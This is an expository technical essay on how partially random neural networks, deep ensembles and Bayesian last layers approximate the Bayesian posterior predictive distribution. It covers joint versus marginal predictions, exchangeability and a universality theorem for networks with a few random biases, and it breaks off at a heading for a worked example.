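# Partly Random Neural Networks and Deep Ensembles as Approximations to the Bayesian Posterior Predictive Distribution

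## The posterior predictive distribution and conditional independence given the parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, its weights and biases. Ordinary training picks one setting of these parameters that fits the training data, and the network uses it for every later prediction. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over settings and averages their predictions, weighting each by how plausible its setting is given the data. This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Averaging matters most when data are scarce, because many settings then fit the data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. Predicting from only one setting ignores this disagreement.

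Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of practical size, because it is an integral with as many dimensions as the network has parameters, often millions. Researchers approximate it with models that take less computation. A partially stochastic network has random values for some of its parameters and fixed, trained values for the rest; a fully stochastic network has random values for all of them. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, its members, which have the same design but start training from different random values. All of these are approximate predictive models because they average predictions over random draws of parameters, whether or not the draws come from the Bayesian posterior.

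### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a network predicts a label y, such as a bird's species, from an input x, such as a photograph. θ denotes all the network's parameters, and D denotes the training data, a collection of inputs with their labels.

The prior, p(θ), expresses beliefs about θ before any data arrive. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, adopts the most common choice for networks: an independent bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around zero for every weight and bias, the same distribution that engineers use to pick random starting values for training. The likelihood, p(y | x, θ), is the probability that the network with parameters θ gives to label y for input x. In classification a last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. For a whole training set, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019),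 in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, multiply one such factor per example. Bayes' rule then combines the two ingredients into the posterior, the distribution over θ once the training data are in:

p(θ | D) = p(θ) × ∏ p(y | x, θ) / Z,

where the product runs over the pairs (x, y) in D and Z is a constant that makes the total probability one.

Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, together with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes. The posterior over the weights therefore has a great many equally high peaks, which Papamarkou and colleagues count among the main reasons it is hard to sample from.

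### The predictive formula and its three assumptions

Now n new inputs x₁, …, xₙ arrive without labels. A distribution over the label of a single input is a marginal prediction. A joint prediction is one distribution over all n labels together, including how they depend on each other. To derive the Bayesian joint prediction, start with the general rule for averaging over an unknown quantity:

p(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ, D) = ∫ p(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ, θ, D) p(θ | x₁…xₙ, D) dθ.

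The integral is over a single θ because we assume that all n inputs share one draw of the parameters, the same draw that produced the training labels.

The next factor gives the labels' probability. It simplifies under the assumption of conditional independence given the parameters, which means that with θ fixed, each label yᵢ depends only on its own input xᵢ. The other labels, the other inputs and the training data D then drop out, and the factor becomes the product of the separate p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) singles out the part of the assumption that concerns the training data, namely that D adds nothing to the prediction of y once θ is known.

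What remains is p(θ | x₁…xₙ, D), which is nearly the posterior but still has the test inputs in its condition. Assume that unlabelled test inputs carry no information about θ. They drop out too, and the formula is complete:

p(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ, D) = ∫ [ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ] p(θ | D) dθ.

Given M draws θ₁, …, θ_M from the posterior, we can approximate the joint posterior predictive distribution by (1/M) Σₘ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₘ). The likelihoods must be multiplied across inputs within each draw before they are averaged across draws.

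### What breaks when an assumption fails

Conditional independence fails whenever a network's output for one input depends on other inputs. Batch normalisation causes this during training because it rescales each example's internal values using its batch's statistics. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a layer that treats each input separately, because otherwise the likelihood would link the training examples and no longer have a clear interpretation.

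Attention between test inputs, which lets one input influence how a transformer network processes another, causes a similar problem at prediction time. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this with a transformer that has random weights. Adding one test point at 100 to a grid of 100 points between −5 and 5 drastically changed the predictions for the original points. Because the model's prediction for an input depends on which other inputs accompany it, its joint predictions do not fit together into one distribution over functions. A network that processes each input separately, with a product likelihood given the weights, does not have this problem. The problem also matters little when the set of test inputs never varies, as when a model fills in the missing pixels of images of one fixed size.

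The assumption that test inputs carry no information about θ is a substantive claim about the prior. According to *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), it holds when the prior treats the labelling rule and the input distribution as independent. If the two are dependent, unlabelled inputs are evidence about θ. For instance, if unlabelled photographs fall into two clear clusters, one may suspect that the boundary between two species lies in the gap between them.

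Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, deliberately drop this assumption because networks stay confident far from the training data, where they should be uncertain. They give every parameter a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀ + d, so the prior widens with the distance d from the training set. For a collection of inputs, d is the largest distance from any of them to its nearest training example, measured in the space of the network's last hidden layer. At the training inputs d is zero, so the training posterior is the ordinary one. To make predictions, they draw parameters from that posterior and reweight the draws to match the wider prior. They tune a scale factor so that images the network misclassified in validation get nearly uniform predictions.

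The distance-aware prior usually improves a network's ability to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. One test measured how well the confidence of a network trained on pictures of clothing separated clothing from handwritten digits, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding the prior to plain variational inference raised the score from 70.31 to 99.70 without changing accuracy on clothing. On one of the harder image sets, where the task was to separate everyday objects from house numbers, the score fell slightly, from 96.73 to 95.24.

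With the distance-aware prior, predictions are no longer coherent with each other. Take one test input close to the training data and one far away. When the model predicts the near input's label alone, it uses a narrow prior. When it predicts both labels jointly, it uses the wide prior that the far input calls for, and the prediction for the near input shifts. Summing the joint prediction over the far input's labels therefore no longer gives the marginal prediction for the near one. Detommaso and colleagues point out that joint and separate predictions differ in their framework, and they choose separate ones as what most users want. A joint prediction differs from a product of separate ones in any Bayesian model with a shared θ, but the distance-aware prior is unusual because the marginal predictions themselves depend on which other inputs are predicted with them. Updating suffers as well,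 because once the far input gets a label and joins the training set, its distance falls to zero and the extra width vanishes, whatever the label was.

Dabrowski and Pagendam (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Inference via Implicit Models and the Posterior Predictive Distribution*, go further in the same direction. In one version of their method, a second network takes the test input and random noise and produces parameters suited to that input. They present this as a gain in flexibility, since a simple primary model can then behave differently in different regions of the input space. It also means that θ no longer describes a single rule for all inputs.

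The remaining assumption is that all inputs share one draw of θ. Averaging over θ separately for each input and then multiplying the averages amounts to drawing new parameters for each input. *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs* (2026) makes the point in a different area of statistics, where the product is justified only if each observation has its own independent parameter. The mistake is easy to overlook because it leaves every marginal prediction unchanged.

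### Two coins

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. The coin's bias corresponds to θ.

| Coin | Heads on one flip | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
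| One-sided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two coins have the same predictive distribution for a single flip. For two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25, while the one-sided coin always lands the same way twice. Averaging over the one-sided coin's bias separately for each flip and multiplying the results would also give each outcome a probability of 0.25, as if the coin were fair.

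The difference matters to anyone who acts on the predictions. Suppose a player wants as many heads as possible in ten flips and may choose either coin for each flip. Always flipping the fair coin gives five heads on average. A player who tries the one-sided coin first, stays with it after heads and switches to the fair coin after tails can expect 0.5 heads on the first flip and 0.75 on each of the other nine, or 7.25 in all. The player could not have found this plan from the marginal predictions alone. Osband and colleagues went on to test how well real methods make joint predictions.

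Joint predictions also fix how a model should learn. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability,

p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁, D) = p(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂, D) / p(y₁ | x₁, D).

The probability of a second head after a first is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for the one-sided coin and 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for the fair coin, so the fair coin's first flip gives no information about its second. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* derives a network's posterior predictive distribution from the same ratio, with the training labels in place of y₁, and shows that it agrees exactly with averaging over the posterior.

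### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

No one has ever observed a shared θ, so the assumption that one exists needs justification. The classical justification comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1930s started from the observations instead. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on their order, so that heads, heads, tails is exactly as likely as tails, heads, heads. The tosses of both coins are exchangeable, but only those of the fair coin meet the stronger condition of independence. As *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) explains, learning is possible when observations are exchangeable but not independent, since strictly independent observations reveal nothing about each other.

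De Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of heads and tails is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of coins with fixed biases, meaning that one can generate it by drawing a bias once at random and then flipping a coin with that bias forever. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, build on the more general version, in which the observations can be of any kind and the infinite sequence determines the hidden quantity θ. Uncertainty about θ is then uncertainty about the long-run behavior of the sequence. If one simulates a thousand future flips of the one-sided coin many times, each simulation is all heads or all tails, while each simulation of the fair coin is close to half heads.

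On this reading, the prior follows from a judgement about data. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) concludes that the usual Bayesian set-up requires a judgement of exchangeability but no metaphysical belief in a "true" model.

De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite exchangeable sequences and can fail for finite ones. For example, if both balls are drawn from an urn that holds one red and one black, the order is irrelevant because red-black and black-red each have probability one half, but no mixture of fixed-bias coins rules out both red-red and black-black. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) is part of a literature on approximate versions of the theorem for finite sequences. Exchangeability can also be false, and *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) notes that it typically fails in adaptive settings. Even when the theorem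 applies, it guarantees only that some hidden quantity exists, not that the weights of the chosen network can represent it. If no parameter setting reproduces the true process, the model is misspecified, and averaging over its posterior does not fix that.

Conditional independence given the parameters shows that a model is a mixture over shared parameter draws, but not that it is the right mixture. For any distribution q(θ), the predictive distribution ∫ [∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] q(θ) dθ satisfies the assumption by construction, because every factor in the product uses the same draw of θ. This is true when q is the exact posterior, and also when q puts weight one fifth on each of five networks, trained or untrained.

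Conditional independence and the marginal predictions together don't determine the joint prediction, as the coins show. For any mixture of coins whose average bias is one half, the probability of two heads is ¼ plus the variance of the bias. This probability is 0.25 for the fair coin, whose bias has variance zero, and 0.5 for the one-sided coin, whose bias has variance ¼. It is 0.26 for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. All three satisfy conditional independence exactly and have identical marginal predictions, but at most one of them is correct about a given coin.

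### Scores and disagreement

The negative log-likelihood scores a prediction as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. For marginal predictions, one usually averages it over test examples. For a joint prediction, one takes minus the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels. Ordinary training also minimises the negative log-likelihood. With softmax outputs it is the cross-entropy loss, and with Gaussian noise around a numerical output it amounts to squared error.

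The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares a predicted distribution q with the true distribution p by summing p × log(p / q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Computing it requires knowing p, so it appears mostly in experiments on synthetic data. The expected negative log-likelihood differs from it by an amount that depends only on p, so both rank predictors in the same order.

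Suppose the one-sided coin always lands heads and we flip it n times. The correct mixture assigns probability ½ to n heads in a row, so its divergence from the truth is log 2, about 0.69, for every n. Under the mixture, only the first flip is uncertain. A predictor that treats the flips as independent assigns the run probability ½ⁿ, so its divergence is n log 2, about 6.9 for ten flips. The two divergences are equal when n = 1.

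Disagreement measures how much the predictions from separate parameter draws differ for one input. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which equals the mutual information between the label and the parameter draw. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log p over the possible labels, which is zero when the prediction is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. For the fair coin, both entropies are log 2, so the disagreement is zero. For the one-sided coin, the averaged prediction has entropy log 2, but the result of each possible coin is certain and has entropy zero, so the disagreement is log 2. Researchers often interpret disagreement as the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove, though *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that it can estimate this badly.

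### Five ways to obtain parameter draws

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training finds the most probable parameter setting by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on large weights that comes from the Gaussian prior. It predicts with that one setting, so its disagreement is always zero and its joint predictions are always products of its marginal predictions.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the parameter setting as a particle sliding across a landscape shaped by the posterior. It repeatedly gives the particle a random push, then accepts or rejects the point where it ends up, using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated motion. If run for long enough, HMC produces draws from the exact posterior, but Izmailov and colleagues report that a single draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised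 chips.

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each random parameter. An optimiser adjusts these Gaussians to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their product and the posterior, as in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning* (2018).

The Laplace approximation centres a multivariate Gaussian on the MAP estimate, narrow in directions where the posterior falls off steeply and wide where it is flat. It adds little computation to ordinary training if the curvature calculation is simplified, but it describes the posterior only near that one solution.

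SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues gradient descent after ordinary training, records the weights at regular intervals and fits a Gaussian to them. In the synthetic-data experiments of *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, SWAG updated its running statistics of the weights 100 times, once every 25 steps, and predictions then used 1,000 parameter draws.

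Mean-field inference, Laplace and SWAG all approximate a posterior with many peaks by a single Gaussian. How serious a defect this is depends on whether the target is the posterior over parameters or the predictive distribution. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, under mild conditions, a network with enough depth and width has mean-field distributions whose predictions come arbitrarily close to the true posterior predictive distribution, contrary to a long-standing intuition that treating parameters as independent is too crude. The proof shows that good approximations exist, but it gives no guarantee for a particular small network.

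Papamarkou and colleagues found something similar with sampling. They ran ten HMC chains on a 29-parameter network that classifies penguins into three species. The chains had not converged (their convergence diagnostic was 1.61, and recent advice is to require less than 1.01), but their averaged predictions classified every test penguin correctly. HMC did less well on a noisy version of a simple logic function, reaching 74.75% accuracy, while a sampler that explored the posterior more widely reached 87.58%. Accuracy is a lenient measure because it depends only on the top label of each marginal prediction.

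So a model can approximate the posterior over parameters poorly and still predict well. It can also get every marginal prediction right while treating a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side as fair. Three properties of any approximate predictive model are therefore worth checking: whether its marginal predictions are right, whether its joint predictions are right, and whether its predictions match those of the Bayesian formula after it updates on new labelled data.

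## A network with a few random biases

A network needs little randomness to make correct marginal predictions. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that if the label consists of n numbers, n random biases placed before the last layer are enough. All the other weights and biases can be fixed. If the network is wide enough, its predictions can get arbitrarily close to any conditional distribution p(y | x) of labels y given inputs x that meets a mild continuity condition. Such a distribution may have one peak at some inputs and two at others. When a network predicts house prices, the label is one number, so the network needs only one random bias, even if it has a billion parameters.

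Earlier results of this kind relied on far more randomness. *Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks* (2019) proves that networks whose units are random switches can approximate any conditional distribution of s binary outputs given d binary inputs. In one family of these networks, each layer has 2^j(s + d − j) units and the number of layers includes a factor of 2^(d−j), so a larger j gives fewer, wider layers. Whatever the value of j, each additional input at least doubles the number of units.

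### The proof

The proof combines two older results. The first is the noise outsourcing lemma, which separates the randomness in a label from the input. Let x describe a house and y its sale price, and let F(y | x) be the probability that the price is at most y. Draw a standard normal number η, convert it to a percentile with the normal distribution function Φ, and read off the price at that percentile:

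y = F⁻¹(Φ(η) | x).

This y has exactly the distribution p(y | x), even though η is independent of the house. A function that turns noise and an input into a label in this way is called a generator, written g(η, x). According to the lemma, a generator exists for essentially any pair of random variables x and y, with any number of noise variables. Generators are not unique, since g(−η, x) is another generator with the same distribution at every x.

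The second result is a 1993 version of the universal approximation theorem. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any accuracy if the network is wide enough and its activation function (the function each unit applies to its total input) is not a polynomial.

Together they nearly give the theorem. If the noise entered the network as n additional inputs, the network would be an ordinary function of n + d numbers, where d is the number of components in x, and it could approximate g. Written out, for every tolerance ε and every bound λ there are fixed weights, a matrix V and a vector u such that

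‖f(Vη + u, x) − g(η, x)‖ < ε

for all x in the region and all η with ‖η‖ ≤ λ. The vector Z = Vη + u is the noise the network receives, and V and u set its spread and mean. The bound λ is there because normal noise has no largest value, while the approximation theorem needs a bounded region. With one noise variable, λ = 4 leaves out about one draw in 16,000.

The additional inputs Z can be replaced by random biases in a first hidden layer with n + d units. Each of the n noise units has incoming weights of zero and a random bias, so its total input is one component of Z. Each of the other d units has a weight of one on a single component of x and zero elsewhere, so its total input is that component. An invertible activation such as tanh loses no information, because a continuous function can undo it. The rest of the network has one hidden layer and receives an input from which Z and x can be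 recovered, so the approximation theorem applies to it.

The ReLU activation, max(·, 0), is not invertible because it maps every negative number to zero. Sharma and colleagues therefore use 2d fixed units instead of d. Half compute max(x, 0), the other half compute max(−x, 0), and subtracting the second set from the first recovers x. The noise units have the same problem, which the published proof does not address. A ReLU unit with a negative random bias outputs zero, and half of all draws are negative if the bias has mean zero. The theorem still holds because u can be chosen freely, so one can choose a mean large enough that Z is positive for every η within the bound λ. The theorem also holds for deeper networks, since the additional layers can copy the numbers forward.

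The lemma allows generators with jumps, but a network with continuous activations is a continuous function of its noise and input, so the theorem assumes that a continuous generator exists. For house prices, this holds if the density of y is positive and changes continuously with x, because the percentile function is then continuous. The assumption fails if y only takes the values 0 and 100, because a continuous function of η cannot jump between them. The theorem requires at least n noise variables for a similar reason, since it is hard for a continuous function to spread a single random number over a whole plane. Extra noise variables do no harm because the generator can ignore them.

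The posterior predictive distribution of a fully stochastic regression network with Gaussian label noise satisfies the theorem's assumption. So for any given training set, some network with n random biases has nearly the same marginal predictions as the fully stochastic one. The theorem does not bound this network's width, show how to find it, or explain how to change its weights when new data arrive.

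### Randomness in the wrong place

Sharma and colleagues stress that their theorem does not cover the standard Bayesian network, in which every weight and bias is random. Adding random units to a layer is harmless, but replacing fixed units with random ones can destroy information about x.

Consider a layer of 100 units that each compute wx + b, where w has mean 1, b has mean 0, both have variance 1, and all draws are independent. Later layers receive 100 noisy readings of x, whose average has mean x and variance (1 + x²)/100. For the inputs 0 and 0.1, the averages differ by 0.1 in expectation and each has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even the best rule for telling the two inputs apart errs about three times in ten. If the true p(y | x) changes sharply between 0 and 0.1, the network will blur the change. With 10,000 units the standard deviation would fall to about 0.01, and the problem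 vanishes in the limit of infinite width.

This example assumes that the later weights are independent of the draw in the first layer. In an exact posterior they generally depend on it, so a later weight can compensate for an earlier one. Mean-field variational inference rules this out because it treats the weights as independent. Some proofs show that mean-field networks with every weight random are expressive, but Sharma and colleagues point out that these proofs let the variance of some weights go to zero, which in effect makes the networks partly random.

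A random last layer fails for a different reason. The input reaches it intact, but no nonlinearity follows to change the shape of the noise distribution. If the fixed layers compute features φ₁(x), …, φ_k(x) and the last layer computes w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_kφ_k(x) + b with Gaussian weights, then y is Gaussian at every x, however deep the fixed part is. Such a network cannot predict that a price will probably be either low or high but not in between. The next section covers the model's other advantages.

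Classification does not need random biases, because a fixed network can output the probability of each class and a single random draw can then pick the label. An ordinary MAP network with a softmax does this, so it is already a universal approximator of conditional distributions. Universality in this sense is a weak property, because a network can have it without any uncertainty about its parameters.

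Keeping the input intact is necessary for the proof but not sufficient, as infinitely deep networks show. In these networks, a continuous time t replaces the layer number, and a differential equation moves the hidden values from t = 0 to t = 1. *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Meunier and colleagues, 2024) lets the weights evolve randomly during part of this time, or lets only some of them do so. It proves that if the hidden state has the same number of dimensions as the input x, starts at x and ends in a linear readout, the network cannot represent a function that equals −1 on a disc and +1 on a ring around it. With probability one, its error exceeds ½ somewhere. For each draw of the weights, the network deforms the hidden values continuously and reversibly. This preserves all information about x but cannot move the disc out of the ring, so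 no linear readout can separate them.

The obstacle disappears when the network has more hidden dimensions than input dimensions. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that a suitable network then comes within ε of a continuous generator at every input, with probability at least 1 − ε. Their proof uses the finite-depth theorem.

### A certificate and a test on a two-peaked target

Given a particular network with some parameters random and others fixed, one would like to know whether the theorem still applies. Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, supply a test, which they call a certificate, for networks with at least two hidden layers and a continuous, strictly monotone, non-polynomial activation. It has two conditions:

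- at least as many first-layer units have a random bias as the label has components;
- at least as many first-layer units have no random parameter as the input has components.

Checking them takes one pass through the first layer's parameters. For a network with eight inputs, one output and two hidden layers of 100 units, this means reading 900 of the 11,101 parameters and finding one unit with a random bias and eight units whose parameters are all fixed.

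The proof follows the one above, with one new step. A unit with a random bias may also have random weights, so its total input is μ(x) + s(x)Z, where the size of the noise, s(x), depends on the input. The network recovers x from the fixed units, then subtracts μ(x) and divides by s(x) to recover Z. This requires s(x) to stay away from zero. A random bias ensures that it does, whereas the noise from a random weight is proportional to x and vanishes at x = 0. Random parameters in later layers do not break the proof because their spread can be made arbitrarily small.

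A network that fails the certificate will pass after a small repair, which makes a few first-layer biases random and fixes all the parameters of the units with the fewest random ones. Linhard and Filippone's method for choosing the random parameters met the first condition on all eight benchmark datasets but often failed the second when the input had many components. The repair never changed more than 34 parameters, or 0.3% of the network.

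Linhard and Filippone also tested how much each condition matters. The target was a distribution with two peaks whose relative weight depends on the input, so no Gaussian prediction could match it. All variants had two hidden layers of 64 units and differed in which parameters were random. Because a poor sampler could hide what a network can represent, they skipped posterior inference and trained each variant directly as a generator. The training loss was the energy score, which is the average distance between the network's samples and the observed label, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. They kept the best of five restarts and measured the Wasserstein-1 distance to the true distribution, which is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The results below are averages over nine held-out inputs and five datasets. The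 first column of distances is for random parameters with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the second is for standard deviations that were also adjusted during training.

| What is random | Random parameters | Distance, fixed spread | Distance, learned spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise as an additional input (reference) | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| One first-layer bias (certified) | 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
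| One first-layer weight | 1 | 0.284 | 0.320 |
| One output-layer parameter | 1 | 0.568 | 0.588 |
| The whole output layer | 64 | 0.495 | 0.465 |
| One first-layer bias, no nonlinearity | 1 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Every weight and bias | 4,353 | 5.411 | 0.111 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

The position of the random parameters mattered far more than their number. Two independent samples from the true distribution were 0.020 apart, so no model could do better than that. A network with a single random bias in the first layer came close to this limit. A network with sixty-four random parameters in the output layer did much worse, and only moderately better than one with no randomness.

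The fully random network's distance of 5.411 is about eight times the error of predicting a single value, but it is weak evidence about Bayesian networks in practice, because the standard deviations of all 4,353 parameters were held at 1 and any real method of inference narrows most of them. When training could adjust the standard deviations, the distance fell to 0.111, since the optimiser could shrink nearly all of them towards zero and approach the certified network. The fully random network fails the certificate in both columns, so the certificate is sufficient for good predictions but not necessary. The experiment used only one artificial target, with one input and one output.

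### Which joint prediction?

All the distances in the table compare predictions at one input at a time, so they would be the same whether one draws the random bias once for all nine inputs or separately for each. The theorem has the same limitation, since its target is the distribution p(y | x) at each x separately.

A small example makes the gap visible. Let η₁ and η₂ be independent standard normal numbers, and compare two generators for a one-dimensional label:

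A: y = η₁

B: y = η₁ cos x + η₂ sin x

Under A, y is standard normal at every x. Under B it is a sum of independent normal numbers with variance cos²x + sin²x = 1, so it is standard normal at every x too. No test on single inputs can distinguish them. For two inputs x and x′ that share the same noise, the correlation between the labels is 1 under A, because the two labels are equal. Under B it is

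cos x cos x′ + sin x sin x′ = cos(x − x′).

Labels are almost equal at nearby inputs, independent at inputs a quarter turn apart, and exact opposites at inputs half a turn apart. Redrawing the noise for each input makes the correlation 0 under both.

The three cases also differ in how much information one label gives about another. Suppose the label at x = 0 is 2. A with shared noise then predicts exactly 2 at x = π/3. For B with shared noise, the label determines that η₁ = 2 but gives no information about η₂, so the prediction at x = π/3 has mean 1 and variance 0.75. With redrawn noise, the prediction there remains standard normal.

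A and B are both continuous, so the theorem covers both. Its error bound holds for all x at once with the same η, so a network with two random biases can approximate either generator, including its correlations. But a training loss that scores each input separately, as the energy score did in the two-peaked test, has the same expected value for A and B, so it cannot favor the one that gives the right joint prediction.

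The percentile construction from the proof is an especially bad choice for shared noise. If a single η sets the percentile for every house, then whenever one house sells at the 90th percentile of its price distribution, every other house also sells at the 90th percentile of its own.

Whether labels should share a random draw depends on where the randomness comes from. Two identical houses may sell for different prices because one buyer was in a hurry. This label noise is independent from sale to sale, so each label needs a new draw. If we don't know how much an additional bedroom adds to the price, we are uncertain about the function. The same unknown amount affects every house, so all labels must share the draw. Bayesian regression networks usually have both kinds of randomness, with shared random parameters and a separate noise term for each label.

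A mixture of the two can have the same marginal predictions as either one. Take a number ρ between 0 and 1 and let

yᵢ = √ρ (η₁ cos xᵢ + η₂ sin xᵢ) + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where all labels share η₁ and η₂ and each label has its own standard normal εᵢ. Every label is standard normal for every value of ρ. The correlation between labels at two different measurements is ρ cos(x − x′). With ρ = ½, many measurements at x = 0 would reduce the predictive variance there from 1 to ½ and no further. With ρ = 0 they would not reduce it at all, and with ρ = 1 a single measurement would remove it.

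In all these versions, the labels are conditionally independent given the parameters θ, but the versions differ in what θ contains. If the labels share the random biases, θ contains those biases and the fixed weights. If each label gets a new draw of the biases, θ contains only the fixed weights, and the labels are independent even without conditioning.

Sharma and colleagues state the theorem for the distribution from which the training examples are drawn independently. Someone who knew that distribution exactly would have no uncertainty about the function, and the only randomness left in p(y | x) would be label noise. On this reading, the theorem describes biases that are redrawn for each label, whereas a Bayesian network uses the same draw for all inputs.

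### Redrawn noise in image generators, and both kinds in a weather model

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the redrawn kind. A GAN has a generator network that turns a random latent vector z into an image or other data point, and a discriminator network that learns to tell generated data from real data. Training the generator to produce data that the discriminator mistakes for real pushes the distribution of generated data towards that of the real data. Filippone and Linhard (2026), in *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, observe that the generator is a partially stochastic network without an input x. Its weights are all fixed, and z is its only source of randomness.

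On this view, one would ideally fit the fixed weights by maximising the probability of the data averaged over z, but that average is intractable. With enough data, maximising it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the generator's. Filippone and Linhard replace this divergence with others they can estimate from samples, and recover the objectives of several well-known GANs. The discriminator in these GANs helps estimate the divergence.

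The universality theorem also holds without x. A wide enough generator can approximate any distribution for which a continuous generator function exists, and such a function generally exists only if there are at least as many latent numbers as data dimensions. Filippone and Linhard illustrate this with 2,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, trying 1, 2 and 10 latent numbers and generators with zero, one or two hidden layers. With one latent number, no generator fitted well, however complex. Image generators nonetheless work with far fewer latent numbers than pixels. Filippone and Linhard use 100 for colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, which contain 49,152 numbers. The usual explanation is that realistic images occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images.

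In Filippone and Linhard's model, each data point has its own latent vector z, so the probability of the whole dataset is a product over data points, and a thousand images give no information about the z of the next one. In the terms used here, z is therefore label noise, although Filippone and Linhard describe it as capturing epistemic uncertainty, the usual term for uncertainty that more data would reduce. A GAN represents uncertainty about its function only if its weights are random as well, as in a Bayesian GAN, which they treat as a separate model.

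*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind weather model that separates the two kinds of randomness. The network predicts the weather six hours ahead from the two preceding states of the atmosphere. Each predicted state has 84 variables at every point of a quarter-degree global grid, or about 87 million numbers. The randomness in each step comes from only 32 normally distributed numbers. They enter the network's normalisation layers, where they in effect shift its weights, and the same 32 numbers apply everywhere on the globe.

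Alet and colleagues trained the model on marginal predictions alone. For each variable and location, the loss compares two sampled forecasts y¹ and y² with the observed value y:

½(|y¹ − y| + |y² − y|) − ½|y¹ − y²|.

This is the continuous ranked probability score, which is the same as the energy score for a single number. Averaging it over locations rewards a correct distribution at each place but doesn't measure how places vary together. The forecasts still had realistic spatial structure, and in most of Alet and colleagues' comparisons it was better than that of GenCast, an earlier model trained directly on the joint distribution.

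They attribute this to the design of the network. With only 32 numbers, the network cannot vary its 87 million outputs independently, and because it uses the same parameters at every location, each draw changes the forecast coherently across the map. The loss alone could not have ensured this, since A and B in the cosine example would score equally well. The result therefore depends on the architecture, and a network built differently might not reproduce it.

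The model draws 32 new random numbers at each six-hour step because they represent unresolved physical processes that the recorded state of the atmosphere leaves out. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, Alet and colleagues train a deep ensemble of four networks and use the same network throughout each 15-day forecast. They make 14 forecasts with each network for a given date, 56 in total.

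## A network with a random last layer

Sharma and colleagues point out that a network whose only random weights are in the last layer is universal only in classification. But for a regression network of this kind, the exact posterior predictive distribution can be computed with one small matrix inversion and no sampling.

The construction starts from an ordinary trained network. Freeze everything below its last layer, so that the frozen part turns each input x into a fixed list of numbers, the features φ(x). One of these is a constant 1, which gives the last layer a bias. Then discard the trained last-layer weights and fit a Bayesian linear regression to the features:

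y = wᵀφ(x) + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance s² and the weights w have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance α in every direction. Researchers call this a neural linear model or a Bayesian last layer.

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs, and let Y be the list of training labels. The posterior over w is Gaussian, with covariance V and mean m given by Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*:

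V = (I/α + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹ and m = VΦᵀY/s².

At an input x, the predicted label has mean mᵀφ(x) and variance s² + φ(x)ᵀVφ(x). The first term of the variance comes from label noise and the second from uncertainty about w. The labels at two inputs x and x′ have covariance φ(x)ᵀVφ(x′), because they depend on the same w but have independent noise.

### A worked example

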